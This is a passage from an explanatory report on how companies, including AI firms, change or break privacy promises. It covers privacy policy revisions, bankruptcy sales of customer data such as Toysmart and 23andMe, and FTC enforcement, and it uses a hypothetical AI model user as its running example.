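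*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared 74 versions of AI companies' privacy policies and identified 3,463 changes to individual sentences. OpenAI had 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about one every two and a half months. The study left out the main policies of Google and Meta, which cover far more than AI, so these figures omit two companies with especially strong advertising interests.

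The companies made most of their changes to the sections on what data they collect and how they use it, often when they launched a product. The French company Mistral, for example, said it did "not collect private or customer data" until December 2023, when it launched a product and began describing what it collected. Companies also responded to regulators, but more slowly. A month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis and its use of data for training. Tao and colleagues caution that such timing doesn't prove cause.

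Some edits favored users. OpenAI added the word "only" to a sentence about storing personal information, which narrowed what it allowed. Others were worse for them, as when Mistral began calling its methods for filtering out personal data "good practices" instead of "best practices". Tao and colleagues sorted the changes by subject, not by whether they helped users, so their totals don't show which kind was more common. They also found that about three quarters of sentences in the 2025 policies contained a vague word such as "might". A company can change its behavior considerably without breaking a promise worded that way.

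None of these figures measures the share of promises that companies keep, and news coverage is a poor substitute because journalists report broken promises more often than kept ones. Suppose companies make 1,000 privacy promises and break 50 of them in a year. If journalists report 40 of the broken promises and five of the 950 kept ones, 89% of the stories would be about broken promises, though only 5% of promises were broken. The same bias affects the choice of cases here. Coverage doesn't always exaggerate the problem, though, because it can also miss changes. Zoom's went largely unnoticed for months, and outsiders may never discover others.

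Some promises have lasted. WhatsApp still encrypts messages, and Google does not appear to have reversed its 2017 decision to stop using Gmail messages to personalize ads. Signal, a messaging app run by a nonprofit, promises to hold almost nothing about its users. When a US grand jury demanded its records in 2016, it could supply only the dates an account was created and last connected. All three promises were probably easier to keep than one about Irene's chats would be, since WhatsApp and Signal can't read the messages and Google still had people's searches for personalizing ads.

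Even a promise that companies rarely break can be risky to rely on for a long time. If a company has the same chance *h* of breaking a promise each year, the probability that the promise lasts *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. For illustration, if *h* is 5%, a promise has a 93% chance of lasting the 18 months for which Google keeps Gemini chats by default, but only a 60% chance of lasting ten years. Google's promise about DoubleClick's data looked secure for more than eight years before Google deleted the promise. Irene would therefore be safer if the company kept her chats for a shorter time, even if she couldn't tell which promises it was likely to break.

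## Can a bankrupt company sell data it promised not to share?

Google, Amazon and Mozilla all expected to keep most of their users when they changed their promises. A bankrupt company may have no future business to protect. Its managers have to raise money for its creditors, the people and firms it owes, and its customer records may be among the few remaining assets that anyone wants to buy.

Porter writes in *Confessions of a Consumer Privacy Ombudsman* that a solvent company's priority is to follow privacy law and keep its customers happy, while an insolvent company concentrates on repaying creditors. In *Privacy Theater in the Bankruptcy Courts* (2023), Bradley, a bankruptcy scholar, adds that fines are a much weaker deterrent to insolvent companies, because a regulator that wins a case may be unable to collect. Such companies also tend to lose the staff who run their computer systems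 and remember what the company promised. Under the earlier model of when relaxing a promise is profitable, a company with no future income to lose would gain from selling its data at almost any price.

### Toysmart's customer list

Toysmart was an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney. It collected names, addresses and children's birthdays, and told customers that their personal information "is never shared with a third party". On 22 May 2000 it announced that it was closing, and it offered its customer list for sale along with its other assets. TRUSTe, a nonprofit that had licensed Toysmart to display its privacy seal, alerted the FTC. By the time the FTC sued in July, Toysmart's creditors had forced it into bankruptcy.

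The FTC settled within two weeks of suing. Under the terms it announced, Toysmart could sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and take over its obligations for the data. Toysmart also agreed to destroy information it had collected from children without a parent's consent, according to CNN Money's *FTC, Toysmart.com settle* (2000).

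The commissioners approved the settlement three to two, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *FTC Permits Restricted Sale of Toysmart Customer Data* (2000). They disagreed about what "third party" meant. *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* argued that Toysmart's failure did not cancel its promise, but that a buyer who took Toysmart's place would be keeping that promise. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* pointed out that the FTC's own complaint had treated a transfer to any third party as illegal. *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* said that finding a similar buyer was no substitute for asking the customers.

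Massachusetts and 46 other states also objected to the settlement. The bankruptcy judge, Carol Kenner, postponed a ruling until an acceptable buyer came forward, according to ClickZ's *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (2001) reports that in January 2001 a Disney subsidiary agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed. Toysmart's customers were lucky that the company's owner, Disney, still had a reputation with parents to protect, which may be why it paid.

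So nobody ever bought the list on the FTC's conditions. Those conditions nevertheless became the model for later sales.

### What the law requires

Senator Patrick Leahy cited Toysmart when he argued for a change in bankruptcy law. He told the Senate that once a company promised to keep children's information confidential, it would stay confidential. Congress passed his amendment in 2005, creating the consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on a sale of personal data.

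The main rule is section 363(b)(1) of the Bankruptcy Code. It does not ban data sales, as Jimerson Firm's *Data Sales Under Section 363* (2026) explains, but sets out a series of questions:

1. Did the company give customers a policy that prohibits transferring their personal information to unaffiliated parties, and was that policy in effect on the day the bankruptcy began? If not, this rule doesn't stop the sale.
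2. If there was such a policy, is the proposed sale still consistent with it? If so, the sale can go ahead without an ombudsman.
3. If the sale would break the policy, the court must order the appointment of an ombudsman at least seven days before the hearing. Do the circumstances and conditions of the sale, including anything the ombudsman reports, justify approving it?
4. Has anyone shown that the sale would violate another law? If not, the court may approve it.

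The ombudsman can tell the court what customers stand to lose or gain and suggest ways to reduce the harm, but cannot block the sale. The ombudsman's fee comes out of the money available for creditors. Bradley notes that the last question seems to favor the seller, because someone else has to show that the sale is illegal. Few customers will hire a lawyer to do so.

The rule also does not apply to many sales. It covers only information that people gave the company to get a product or service. The information must also be an identifier on a short list, such as a name, address or phone number, or be linked to one. A company can avoid the rule by transferring its data through a reorganization plan, a court-approved plan for restructuring the company or winding it up. The casino company Caesars sold information about millions of customers in its bankruptcy without an ombudsman, partly for this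 reason.

### Irene's memories under two policies

Suppose the company that makes Irene's assistant goes bankrupt. A lender offers to buy a list of users who are in debt, and a rival assistant company offers to buy the whole business.

Under a strict policy, the company has promised Irene, "We will never share your personal information with third parties." What she typed about her debt, her pregnancy and her job search is stored under her name, so the rule probably covers it. Selling it to either the lender or the rival would arguably break the promise, so the court would need an ombudsman's advice. The ombudsman would probably recommend the Toysmart conditions, which would rule out the lender. The rival could probably still buy the assistant's memories of her if it agreed to keep the old policy, perhaps after giving her a chance to opt out.

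Even then, a seller could argue that the rule does not cover some of Irene's records. She never told the assistant that she is anxious about money, so if its software inferred this, she did not "provide" the information in the ordinary sense. The same argument might apply to the clinic's emails, which someone else wrote and the assistant read through her connected account.

Some privacy policies, such as OpenAI's, say that the company may transfer user data to a buyer in a bankruptcy. The sale to the rival would be consistent with such a policy, so the law would not require an ombudsman. Whether the policy would also allow the sale to the lender depends on its wording. A clause that lets data pass to a successor along with the company's other assets doesn't obviously allow the company to sell a list of people in debt separately.

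Other laws may still restrict a sale that a company's privacy policy allows. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered state genetic privacy laws before approving a sale in *23andMe Holding Co., et al* (2025), although 23andMe's policy had included a warning about such transfers since 2007.

A company could also replace the strict policy with the permissive one shortly before filing for bankruptcy. Under a literal reading of the law, only the permissive policy then counts, even for things Irene said under the strict one. General Motors added a transfer provision to its policy about a month before its 2009 bankruptcy. The ombudsman applied the earlier policies instead, because privacy law generally holds a company to what it promised when it collected the data. That reading seems fairer, but Bradley found it was probably a minority view.

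Transfer clauses are now so common that few companies would need this trick. Amazon revised its policy within weeks after Judge Kenner postponed her ruling on Toysmart, apparently in response to the case. In 2015 The New York Times found that 85 of the 99 website policies it examined allowed the company to transfer users' information in a sale, merger or bankruptcy.

### RadioShack

The best-known test of the ombudsman system was the 2015 bankruptcy of the electronics retailer RadioShack. The company had promised not to sell its customers' data, but it put information about more than 117 million people up for sale.

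Jessica Rich, the FTC official who had warned Facebook and WhatsApp a year earlier, defended the Toysmart conditions in a letter to the ombudsman, Elise Frejka. Rich argued that a buyer who continues the business is in effect its new owner and wants to keep its customers, while the highest bidder in an open auction might have no such reason to treat customers' data well. But she accepted that bankruptcy "presents special circumstances", including the need to raise money for creditors, and wrote that the FTC's concerns would be "greatly diminished" if RadioShack's buyer met conditions like Toysmart's.

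According to Bradley, Frejka and the regulators negotiated limits on the sale that protected much of the most sensitive information. Frejka's fees came to $119,861, about a tenth of a cent for each person in the records. The protection was cheap, but the FTC's involvement and the press coverage probably contributed a good deal to it. Bradley says regulators and journalists are rarely this active.

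### What ombudsmen usually do

Bradley and his team searched US bankruptcy court records from 2005 to mid-2020. They found 141 cases in which a company proposed to sell consumer data and an ombudsman filed a written report, or fewer than ten a year. American companies filed thousands of bankruptcies annually, though many had little consumer data to sell.

The ombudsmen nearly always recommended allowing the sale, with conditions. These were usually modeled on Toysmart's, Bradley explains in *Privacy for Sale* (2023), and included a requirement that the buyer use the data for the same purpose as the seller. Most ombudsmen also wanted customers to receive notice and a chance to opt out, and many restricted later changes to the privacy policy. None approved a sale to a data broker, a company that trades in personal information. Courts generally accepted the recommendations.

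These conditions could matter a great deal to Irene, since a broker might sell information about her debt and job search to anyone who paid. But the study can't show how much protection the ombudsmen added, because many sellers had already found a buyer in the same business, perhaps because such a buyer would pay the most. The sample also leaves out sales that no ombudsman reviewed, where abuses would be easier to hide.

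Ombudsmen often had little time. In about a fifth of the cases, they filed their first report less than a week after their appointment. In the bankruptcy of the sporting goods chain Gander Mountain, the ombudsman had four days, including a weekend. The median report was 15 pages long, and much of the text was quoted from privacy policies or copied from earlier reports, sometimes with the typos. Bradley doesn't blame the ombudsmen for reusing sound legal analysis, but doubts that this work requires a privacy expert.

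He calls the system "privacy theater" because it reassures people more than it protects them. Companies have also learned to avoid it. In 80 cases, his team found standard wording in court documents that no ombudsman was necessary. Some companies hired a former ombudsman to write a favorable statement before they filed for bankruptcy. Such an expert may have more time to investigate than an ombudsman the court brings in at the last minute, but the seller chooses and pays the expert.

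Ombudsmen have reasons for letting sales proceed. Porter, a former ombudsman, defended approving a sale partly because it included dozens of fully staffed shops ready for the holiday season. Blocking it could have put people out of work. Other ombudsmen argued that data would be safer with a solvent buyer than with a bankrupt company that could no longer pay for security. That may be true, but destroying the data would eliminate the risk, and ombudsmen were reluctant to propose it.

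### Proposals for reform

Bradley proposes extending the law to all personal data and to sales through reorganization plans. Sellers would have to prove that a sale was legal and notify the FTC and state regulators. Ombudsmen would represent customers and leave judges to weigh the creditors' interests. He also suggests a cheaper alternative, in which government lawyers or the judge would apply the usual conditions without an outside expert.

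*Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025), a Harvard Law Review note that builds on his study, agrees about the weaknesses but would give ombudsmen more power. It cites Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender with data on about 600,000 customers, as a better example. Celsius argued that its policy allowed the sale, but the judge used his discretion to appoint an ombudsman anyway. The ombudsman wrote an 86-page report on the risks to those customers and recommended leaving some inactive accounts out of the sale. A judge could also appoint an ombudsman in Irene's case if the company's policy allowed the sale, but wouldn't have to.

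Stricter bankruptcy rules might encourage companies to sell their data before they file. The online retailer Choxi did something similar in August 2016, before it went bankrupt, when it licensed about 125,000 customer records to a creditor in breach of its own policy. Bradley therefore also proposes that any company, solvent or not, should have to notify regulators or get their approval before transferring consumer data. He would extend scrutiny to new uses of data within a company when it changes its business, which might have applied to Google's decision to combine its records in 2012.

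Congress has considered a narrower change. At a June 2025 hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *23 and You* (2025), the committee's chairman, Chuck Grassley, complained that the Bankruptcy Code's definition of personal information does not include genetic data. He had co-sponsored Senator John Cornyn's Don't Sell My DNA Act, which aims to fill some of the gaps in the law. A year later, Jimerson Firm was still describing the test that Congress adopted in 2005, which suggests that the law had not changed. Even if the bill passed, it would do little to protect other information an AI assistant remembers, such as a user's debts.

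## What did the sale of 23andMe show?

The Senate held its June 2025 hearing while 23andMe was trying to sell its customers' genetic data in bankruptcy. Customers had sent in saliva to learn about their ancestry and their risk of certain illnesses. Like Irene's assistant, the company kept lasting records of very personal facts and had promised to look after them. It filed for bankruptcy on 23 March 2025, after running short of money partly because of legal claims over a 2023 breach in which hackers accessed the personal data of about 7 million customers.

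### The auction

Seven bidders took part in a three-day auction in May 2025, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025). Bidding opened at $52 million, and the drug company Regeneron won with $256 million. Regeneron promised to honor 23andMe's privacy policies, but more than two dozen states sued to stop the sale. They argued that genetic information is unlike the property usually sold in a bankruptcy, according to OPB's *Judge OKs sale of 23andMe to a nonprofit led by its founder* (2025).

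TTAM Research Institute was the backup bidder, at $146 million. Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up the nonprofit after the bankruptcy filing to buy the company back. After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. The court allowed a final round, Regeneron did not raise its bid, and TTAM won. Its offer came to about $23 for each of the 13 million customers, though that price also covered the rest of the business.

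About 1.9 million people, or roughly one customer in eight, deleted their accounts between the filing and the June hearing. The earlier model of when relaxing a promise pays used an invented number for the share of users who leave, and real figures like this one are rare. But these customers were reacting to a widely reported bankruptcy, and the company had emailed all of them about the change of ownership. A quiet change to an assistant's terms would probably drive away a far smaller share. The customers who stayed did not necessarily all approve of the sale, since some had lost their login details, ignored the emails or died.

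### What 23andMe had told its customers

23andMe repeatedly assured customers on its website that they controlled their genetic information. It wrote in a summary at the top of earlier privacy statements that it "does not sell, lease, or rent your individual-level Personal Information without explicit consent". Until December 2022, it told Californians in bold type, "we do not sell your Personal Information".

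In every version of its main privacy statement since 2007, 23andMe also told customers that it might sell their information in a merger, acquisition or sale of assets, and that the statement would then apply to the buyer. It added the word "bankruptcy" in 2022. New customers had to tick a box confirming that they had read the statement, but they could do so without opening it.

Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, served as the consumer privacy ombudsman. In a report of more than 200 pages, he gave the prominent promises more weight than the clause. Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* quotes his conclusion that a typical customer was "highly unlikely" to have understood what they were agreeing to about a sale in bankruptcy. The company had updated its privacy statement 22 times since 2007, and many customers rarely logged in, so they may never have seen the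 changes.

Richards could not rule out that the sale would break other laws, and he thought it would do more harm than good without customers' consent. He recommended that 23andMe ask each customer for separate consent before transferring their data, even if the law didn't require it. Failing that, he suggested that the buyer could take the data but not use it until the customer agreed. His weakest option was to tell customers about the sale and remind them that they could delete their data.

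He also wanted the buyer to promise not to use data against customers' best interests, and to let relatives delete the data of someone who had died.

Loeb & Loeb, a law firm, thought Richards's report read like "a conclusion searching for supporting facts". It objected that he had not explained why customers would see a bankruptcy sale differently from a merger. It also objected that he had not considered whether a buyer that took over 23andMe's promises would be keeping them, as Commissioner Thompson had argued about Toysmart. These are fair legal objections, but they don't show that customers knew about the clause, and Richards was probably right that most did not.

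### Why the judge did not require consent

Judge Brian Walsh of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri approved the sale on 27 June 2025. To decide whether the sale complied with 23andMe's privacy policy, he considered only the formal policy in force on the day the company filed for bankruptcy. Richards had argued that each customer was covered by the policy in force when they signed up, together with the promises 23andMe made elsewhere on its website and blogs.

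Walsh thought this was unworkable. Courts use the policy mainly to decide, often within days, whether they need an ombudsman, and he did not believe Congress expected them to search through years of old web pages first. He added that the older versions of the privacy statement would also have allowed the sale. He accepted that a company could loosen its policy just before bankruptcy, but thought this would do limited harm because other laws would still apply and a judge could still appoint an ombudsman.

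If other courts follow Walsh, only the latest version of a bankrupt company's formal policy would count for this test. Irene could not rely on a reassuring help page or a chief executive's blog post.

Walsh agreed with Richards that separate consent would protect customers well, but he refused to require it. He doubted customers would understand why they were being asked, since the business, staff and policies would stay the same after the sale. He also thought a consent requirement might prevent the sale. Wojcicki had testified that the company would need about three years of growth to replace its customers in California and Texas alone.

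23andMe could also avoid asking customers for consent by using a reorganization plan to make TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself. The data would stay with the same company, so there would be no transfer to consent to. 23andMe estimated that preparing such a plan would cost $20 million or more, which Walsh found plausible although he had no direct evidence for it. TTAM's extra privacy commitments would not apply under the plan. Walsh therefore expected that requiring consent would lead to a sale without it, with weaker privacy protections and less money for creditors.

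Many of those creditors were customers whose data had been exposed in the 2023 breach. In effect, selling customers' data helped to compensate them for the company's failure to protect it. The Missouri Attorney General's Office listed the money for their claims among the benefits of the sale.

Walsh's reasoning is hard to fault given the facts he had. But it means that the gap in the law for reorganization plans, which Bradley wants Congress to close, can also weaken protection in ordinary sales. A seller can tell the judge that it will use a plan instead if the conditions are too strict.

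### Selling the company that holds the data

California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah kept up their opposition to the end. All five have genetic privacy laws that generally require a DNA-testing company to get a customer's separate, express consent before transferring or disclosing their genetic data. Agreeing to the company's terms when signing up doesn't count as consent to a later transfer.

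23andMe and TTAM argued that these laws could not block the sale because bankruptcy law allows a company to sell personal data if the sale fits its privacy policy, whatever state law requires. Walsh, who apparently had no precedent to follow, rejected the argument. He imagined a state law that banned companies from selling customer information to people convicted of identity theft. If the argument were right, a bankrupt company could ignore that ban as long as its privacy policy allowed the sale.

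Walsh held that bankruptcy law does not generally override state privacy law, though it might override a particular restriction that conflicted with a clear aim of Congress. This part of the ruling could help customers of other companies whose policies contain a transfer clause.

It didn't help the five states, because 23andMe had structured the sale to avoid their consent rules. The court's sale order, *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025), sets out the steps:

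1. 23andMe creates an empty company, called NewCo, and owns all of it.
2. 23andMe sells the customer data to NewCo, along with most of the business, in return for a written promise to pay.
3. Immediately afterwards, 23andMe sells NewCo to TTAM, which pays $302.5 million in cash.

TTAM then owns NewCo, which owns the data. Walsh found that the sale to NewCo did not "disclose" anything, since the same employees would have access as before. He accepted that it was a transfer, but not to an outsider. He reasoned that if the laws covered every transfer or disclosure, a testing company would need consent from all its customers before a new employee could start work, and consent from Californians before moving their data into a subsidiary with better encryption. He thought no legislature could have meant that, so a wholly owned subsidiary did not count as another "person" or, in California's wording,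 a "third party".

The sale of NewCo to TTAM needed no consent either, because none of the five laws regulates who may own a testing company. But Walsh wrote that a company would still need consent to move genetic data into an affiliate that markets drugs.

The states asked Walsh to look at the result of the sale. 23andMe controlled the data before the sale, and a company owned by TTAM would control it afterwards. Selling the data directly would have had the same result and might well have required consent. Walsh replied that the parties could reach that result in several ways, and that the laws regulated only some of them.

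Texas also based an argument on a law that gives people a property right in their DNA results and "exclusive control" over them. In Walsh's view, a customer who does nothing is not exercising that control. Customers could exercise it by deleting their accounts.

*The 23andMe Court Got It Right; Is that Wrong?*, a post on the bankruptcy law blog Credit Slips, supports the outcome but calls the reasoning about NewCo the weakest part of the opinion. Judge Walsh showed that "transfer" can't cover every movement of data within a company, but he didn't establish whether it covers the move to NewCo. A judge who reads statutes more literally might decide that it does.

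The objection is strong. In all of Walsh's examples, the data stays within one group of companies, whereas 23andMe created NewCo to sell it immediately. Other sellers may copy the structure, although the sale order states that its findings about customer data are "of no precedential value".

None of the five laws would cover what the assistant remembers about Irene, because it isn't genetic data. Even if her state passed a similar law for conversations with assistants, the company could try the same maneuver of moving her chats into a subsidiary and selling the subsidiary, unless the law also required consent for a change of ownership.

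### What TTAM promised

TTAM agreed to keep 23andMe's existing privacy policy and added several commitments:

- Customers can delete their accounts and data, and withdraw from research, in perpetuity.
- TTAM will obey privacy laws from which it might be exempt as a nonprofit.
- It will not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It accepts limits on future mergers, asset sales and bankruptcy transactions.
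- It will offer customers two years of identity-theft monitoring.
- It plans to set up an independent privacy advisory board within 90 days of the sale.
- It will undergo outside security audits every year and give state regulators a summary on request.

Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia dropped their opposition in return for further terms. TTAM agreed, for example, to prepare yearly reports on data breaches, changes to its privacy statements and customers' problems with deletion. Missouri's attorney general said TTAM could not share customer data with foreign entities considered national security risks, according to Ozark Radio News' *Attorney General Bailey Secures Privacy Protections in 23andMe Sale*. These terms applied only to residents of the states that settled, which excluded people in California and Texas, whose governments fought hardest for consent.

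Alaska did better. Sorrell's *Alaska Reaches Privacy Settlement In 23andMe Bankruptcy Case* reports that TTAM agreed to get informed consent before disclosing the data of Alaskans who had not joined its research. This resembles Richards's second option and shows that a buyer will sometimes accept a consent condition, at least in a state where it has few customers.

Most of the settling states had accepted the sale on the grounds that Wojcicki had founded and funded TTAM and would run it, and that nobody would move the data. If the deal had fallen through and 23andMe had turned back to Regeneron, the states could have renewed their objections. If an assistant's maker is sold, its founder is unlikely to run the buyer, so Irene might not get terms this good.

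Walsh declined to order TTAM to act in customers' best interests, as Richards had proposed. He asked who would decide what that duty required, who could sue over it and which tribunal would hear the case. He suggested that Richards take the idea to Congress and state legislatures. He also acknowledged that TTAM might take the business in a direction customers didn't expect. He wrote that once the sale closed, there was "nothing a court can do to ensure that customer data will be protected". Customers would have to rely on regulators, lawsuits and whatever laws then applied.

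### What has happened since

California tried three times to pause the sale. Walsh refused on 7 July 2025, calling the state's appeal "likely to fail" and noting that Californians could still delete their data, according to Insurance Journal's *California Fails to Stop 23andMe Founder From Re-Acquiring Company* (2025). A federal district judge refused three days later, Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* (2025) reports. The Eighth Circuit, the regional appeals court, also refused, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, an announcement by 23andMe's lawyers. The sale closed in mid-July.

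Those refusals may have settled the matter in practice. Once a good-faith buyer has completed a purchase from a bankrupt company, an appeal usually can't undo the sale unless a court had paused it. In August, California dropped its Eighth Circuit appeal, which concerned only whether to pause the sale. In September, the state was still asking the district court to reverse the sale, according to a case summary in Law360's *The People of the State of California v. 23andMe Holding Co* (2025).

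Outsiders can check that TTAM, which now operates as 23andMe Research Institute, has kept some of its promises. It announced its privacy advisory board on 30 October (23andMe Research Institute, 2025), more than two weeks after the 90-day deadline, though the board may have formed earlier.

The institute's privacy statement has changed little. ConductAtlas (2026) recorded an update in May that mainly corrected the owner's name and told telehealth patients that a separate notice covers their medical records. In July, the institute still told customers they could leave its research "at any time", according to ConductAtlas' *23andMe Privacy Statement* (2026).

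It is harder to tell whether the institute has kept its other commitments. The yearly audit is supposed to test whether the institute carries out deletion requests, a kind of check that users of AI assistants lack. But state regulators receive the audit summaries and reports only if they ask, and on a "highly confidential basis". Customers therefore have to trust their attorney general to ask for the reports and act on them.

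The institute also still needs money. In June 2026 the 23andMe Research Institute (2026) appointed its first announced head of philanthropy, to build a fundraising operation. Donors might leave a charity that misused genetic data, so the institute has a reason to be careful. But if donations fall short, the database will be one of its most valuable assets.

Several large settlements in 2026 concern the 2023 breach and are not penalties for the sale. The payments come from Chrome Holding Co., the new name of the bankrupt 23andMe, and not from the institute that now has the data.

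| Settlement over the 2023 breach | Amount |
|---|---|
| Class action by US customers | $46.75 million |
| Group of states, July 2026 | $18 million |
| California, October 2026 (awaiting court approval) | $6 million |

The first two amounts come from the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe*, which says the states accepted $18 million because the bankrupt company had limited funds and many other claims to pay. California had sued separately. In July Walsh ruled that the company's reorganization plan barred the state from seeking money, according to Insurance Journal's *California Cannot Seek Damages From 23andMe Successor Over 2023 Data Breach* (2026). The state still secured $6 million three months later (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*,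 2026). Smalley's *23andMe successor settles with California for $6 million over cybersecurity failings* (2026) reports that customers also keep the right to delete their data and have their saliva samples destroyed.

The three settlements add up to about $10 for each person affected by the breach, less than half of what TTAM paid per customer for the business.

23andMe transferred its customers' sensitive data to a new owner without asking them for separate consent. So far, the institute that now holds the data is not known to have used it for a new purpose. The changes ConductAtlas described do not announce one, but a privacy statement would not necessarily reveal it. It is also early to judge, since the institute has had the data for less than a year and a half, and both Facebook and Google waited longer than that before they loosened the promises about WhatsApp and DoubleClick.

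## Which laws limit new uses of data already collected?

If the 23andMe Research Institute announced a new use for its customers' DNA data, the customers would have to rely on privacy law, because the bankruptcy court's role ended with the sale. Irene would also have to rely on privacy law if her assistant's maker began choosing ads based on what she had already told the assistant. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so she would depend mainly on her state's laws and on the FTC, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. People in the European Union have broader rights, which apply whether or not the company made a promise.

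### How the FTC treats a changed promise

Gateway Learning, which sold "Hooked on Phonics" reading lessons for children, told parents on its website that it did not "sell, rent or loan" their personal information without explicit consent. In April 2003 it began renting their names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories to marketers, along with their children's gender and age range. Two months later it rewrote its privacy policy to allow the rentals. It kept renting out records collected before the change and did not tell parents that the policy had changed.

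According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Complaint* (2004), Gateway deceived parents by breaking its promise and failing to announce its policy change. The FTC also charged that Gateway acted unfairly by applying the new policy to information parents had given under the old one.

The unfairness charge matters most for Irene because it concerns the policy change itself. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Gateway's customers could hardly avoid the harm, since the company already had their information. The injury doesn't have to be dramatic; the FTC (2004) pointed to unwanted direct mail.

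Gateway Learning settled with the FTC. *In the Matter of Gateway Learning Corp., Decision and Order* (2004) barred the company from sharing a customer's previously collected data with third parties unless that customer had actively agreed. The company needed the same consent before applying any later material change in its privacy policy to data it already held. "You can change the rules but not after the game has been played," said Howard Beales, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, in the agency's announcement.

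Gateway's old policy had a clause promising to announce material changes and let customers opt out. The FTC still required opt-in consent, which suggests that such a clause doesn't free a company from its promises about data it has already collected. But Gateway never gave the promised notice, so the FTC didn't need to decide whether a clear notice and an easy opt-out would have been enough. Gateway also admitted no violation, and no court ruled on the FTC's reasoning. When a commenter asked about banks, the FTC (2004) replied that the order did not change the separate law on financial privacy.

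The FTC took the same position in its 2014 letter about WhatsApp and in a 2023 case against 1Health, a genetic testing company formerly called Vitagene. In 2020 the company rewrote its policy to allow sharing customers' data with more kinds of businesses, including supermarket chains and supplement makers. The FTC alleged that the company applied the new policy to existing customers without telling them or asking for their consent.

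In a February 2024 post, FTC staff applied the rule to AI companies. They warned that it may be unfair or deceptive to start training AI on users' data and to announce this only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to the terms. They also wrote that a business cannot "unilaterally renege" on its privacy commitments after collecting the data. A company that emails every user about the change could argue that it isn't surreptitious, but if the company only offers an opt-out, it is arguably still reneging unilaterally on its commitments to everyone who doesn't respond.

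### Health data in ads, and models built on photos

BetterHelp, an online counseling service, promised to use and disclose health data only for limited purposes. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave Facebook, Snapchat and other companies users' email addresses and answers to health questionnaires for advertising. A 2023 order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, stop sharing health data for advertising, and tell the recipients to delete the data they had received.

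This would help Irene if her assistant's maker told Facebook that she was pregnant. It would help her less if the company used that information to choose ads on its own system, because it wouldn't be disclosing anything.

The FTC's case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app called Ever, is closer to first-party use. Everalbum combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop facial recognition, which it used in the app and sold to business customers without giving them the photos. In a 2021 settlement, the FTC required the company to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photos or videos.

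Such an order goes further than deleting a user's chats, which leaves a trained model unchanged. But it is much easier to impose on one app's facial recognition system than on a model that a billion people use, so a regulator might settle for less against a large AI company. The FTC's case also rested on deception, because Everalbum had misled users about when it applied facial recognition and had broken its promise to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The FTC did not allege that using the photos for a new purpose was illegal in itself.

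### Where the FTC's protection runs out

Christopher Mufarrige, head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, said in March 2026 that "the FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026). The agency had just settled with the dating site OkCupid for giving photos and other data to Clarifai, an AI company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) explains that OkCupid's policy listed the kinds of business that could receive user data, and Clarifai did not fit any of them. If the list had been vaguer, OkCupid might have been able to share the same data without breaking its promise.

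Google has promised not to use Gemini chats to choose ads, so the FTC would have a promise to enforce if Google began using them that way without consent. The FTC would find it much harder to act against a company that had always reserved the right to use chats for "personalization."

The OkCupid case also came very late. OkCupid shared the data with Clarifai in 2014. More than eleven years later, Clarifai certified that it had deleted about three million photos on 7 April 2026, and it later said it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*.

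| Company and year of settlement | Payment | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway Learning, 2004 | $4,608 | Opt-in consent before sharing old data |
| Everalbum, 2021 | None announced | Delete certain photos and the models built with users' photos |
| BetterHelp, 2023 | $7.8 million | No sharing of health data for advertising |
| 1Health, 2023 | $75,000 | Consent before sharing health data |
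| OkCupid, 2026 | None | No misleading statements about data |

Gateway paid exactly what it had earned from the rentals. If a company only has to hand back its earnings when caught, it loses no money by breaking its promise, and it keeps the profit if nobody notices. The FTC can seek much larger penalties from a company that violates an existing order, up to $50,120 per violation in 2023, but that does not deter a first offense.

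Cases about retroactive changes to privacy policies are also rare. When FTC staff warned AI companies about such changes in 2024, they cited only two cases, Gateway and 1Health, which were 19 years apart. The FTC had brought a similar charge against Facebook in 2011.

The FTC's priorities may now change faster when a new president takes office. President Trump removed two of its commissioners in March 2025. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a president may remove commissioners at will, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). A president could use this power to demand either tougher or weaker privacy enforcement, but a company planning to change how it uses memories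 now has more reason to consider its relationship with the White House.

### The 2026 inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

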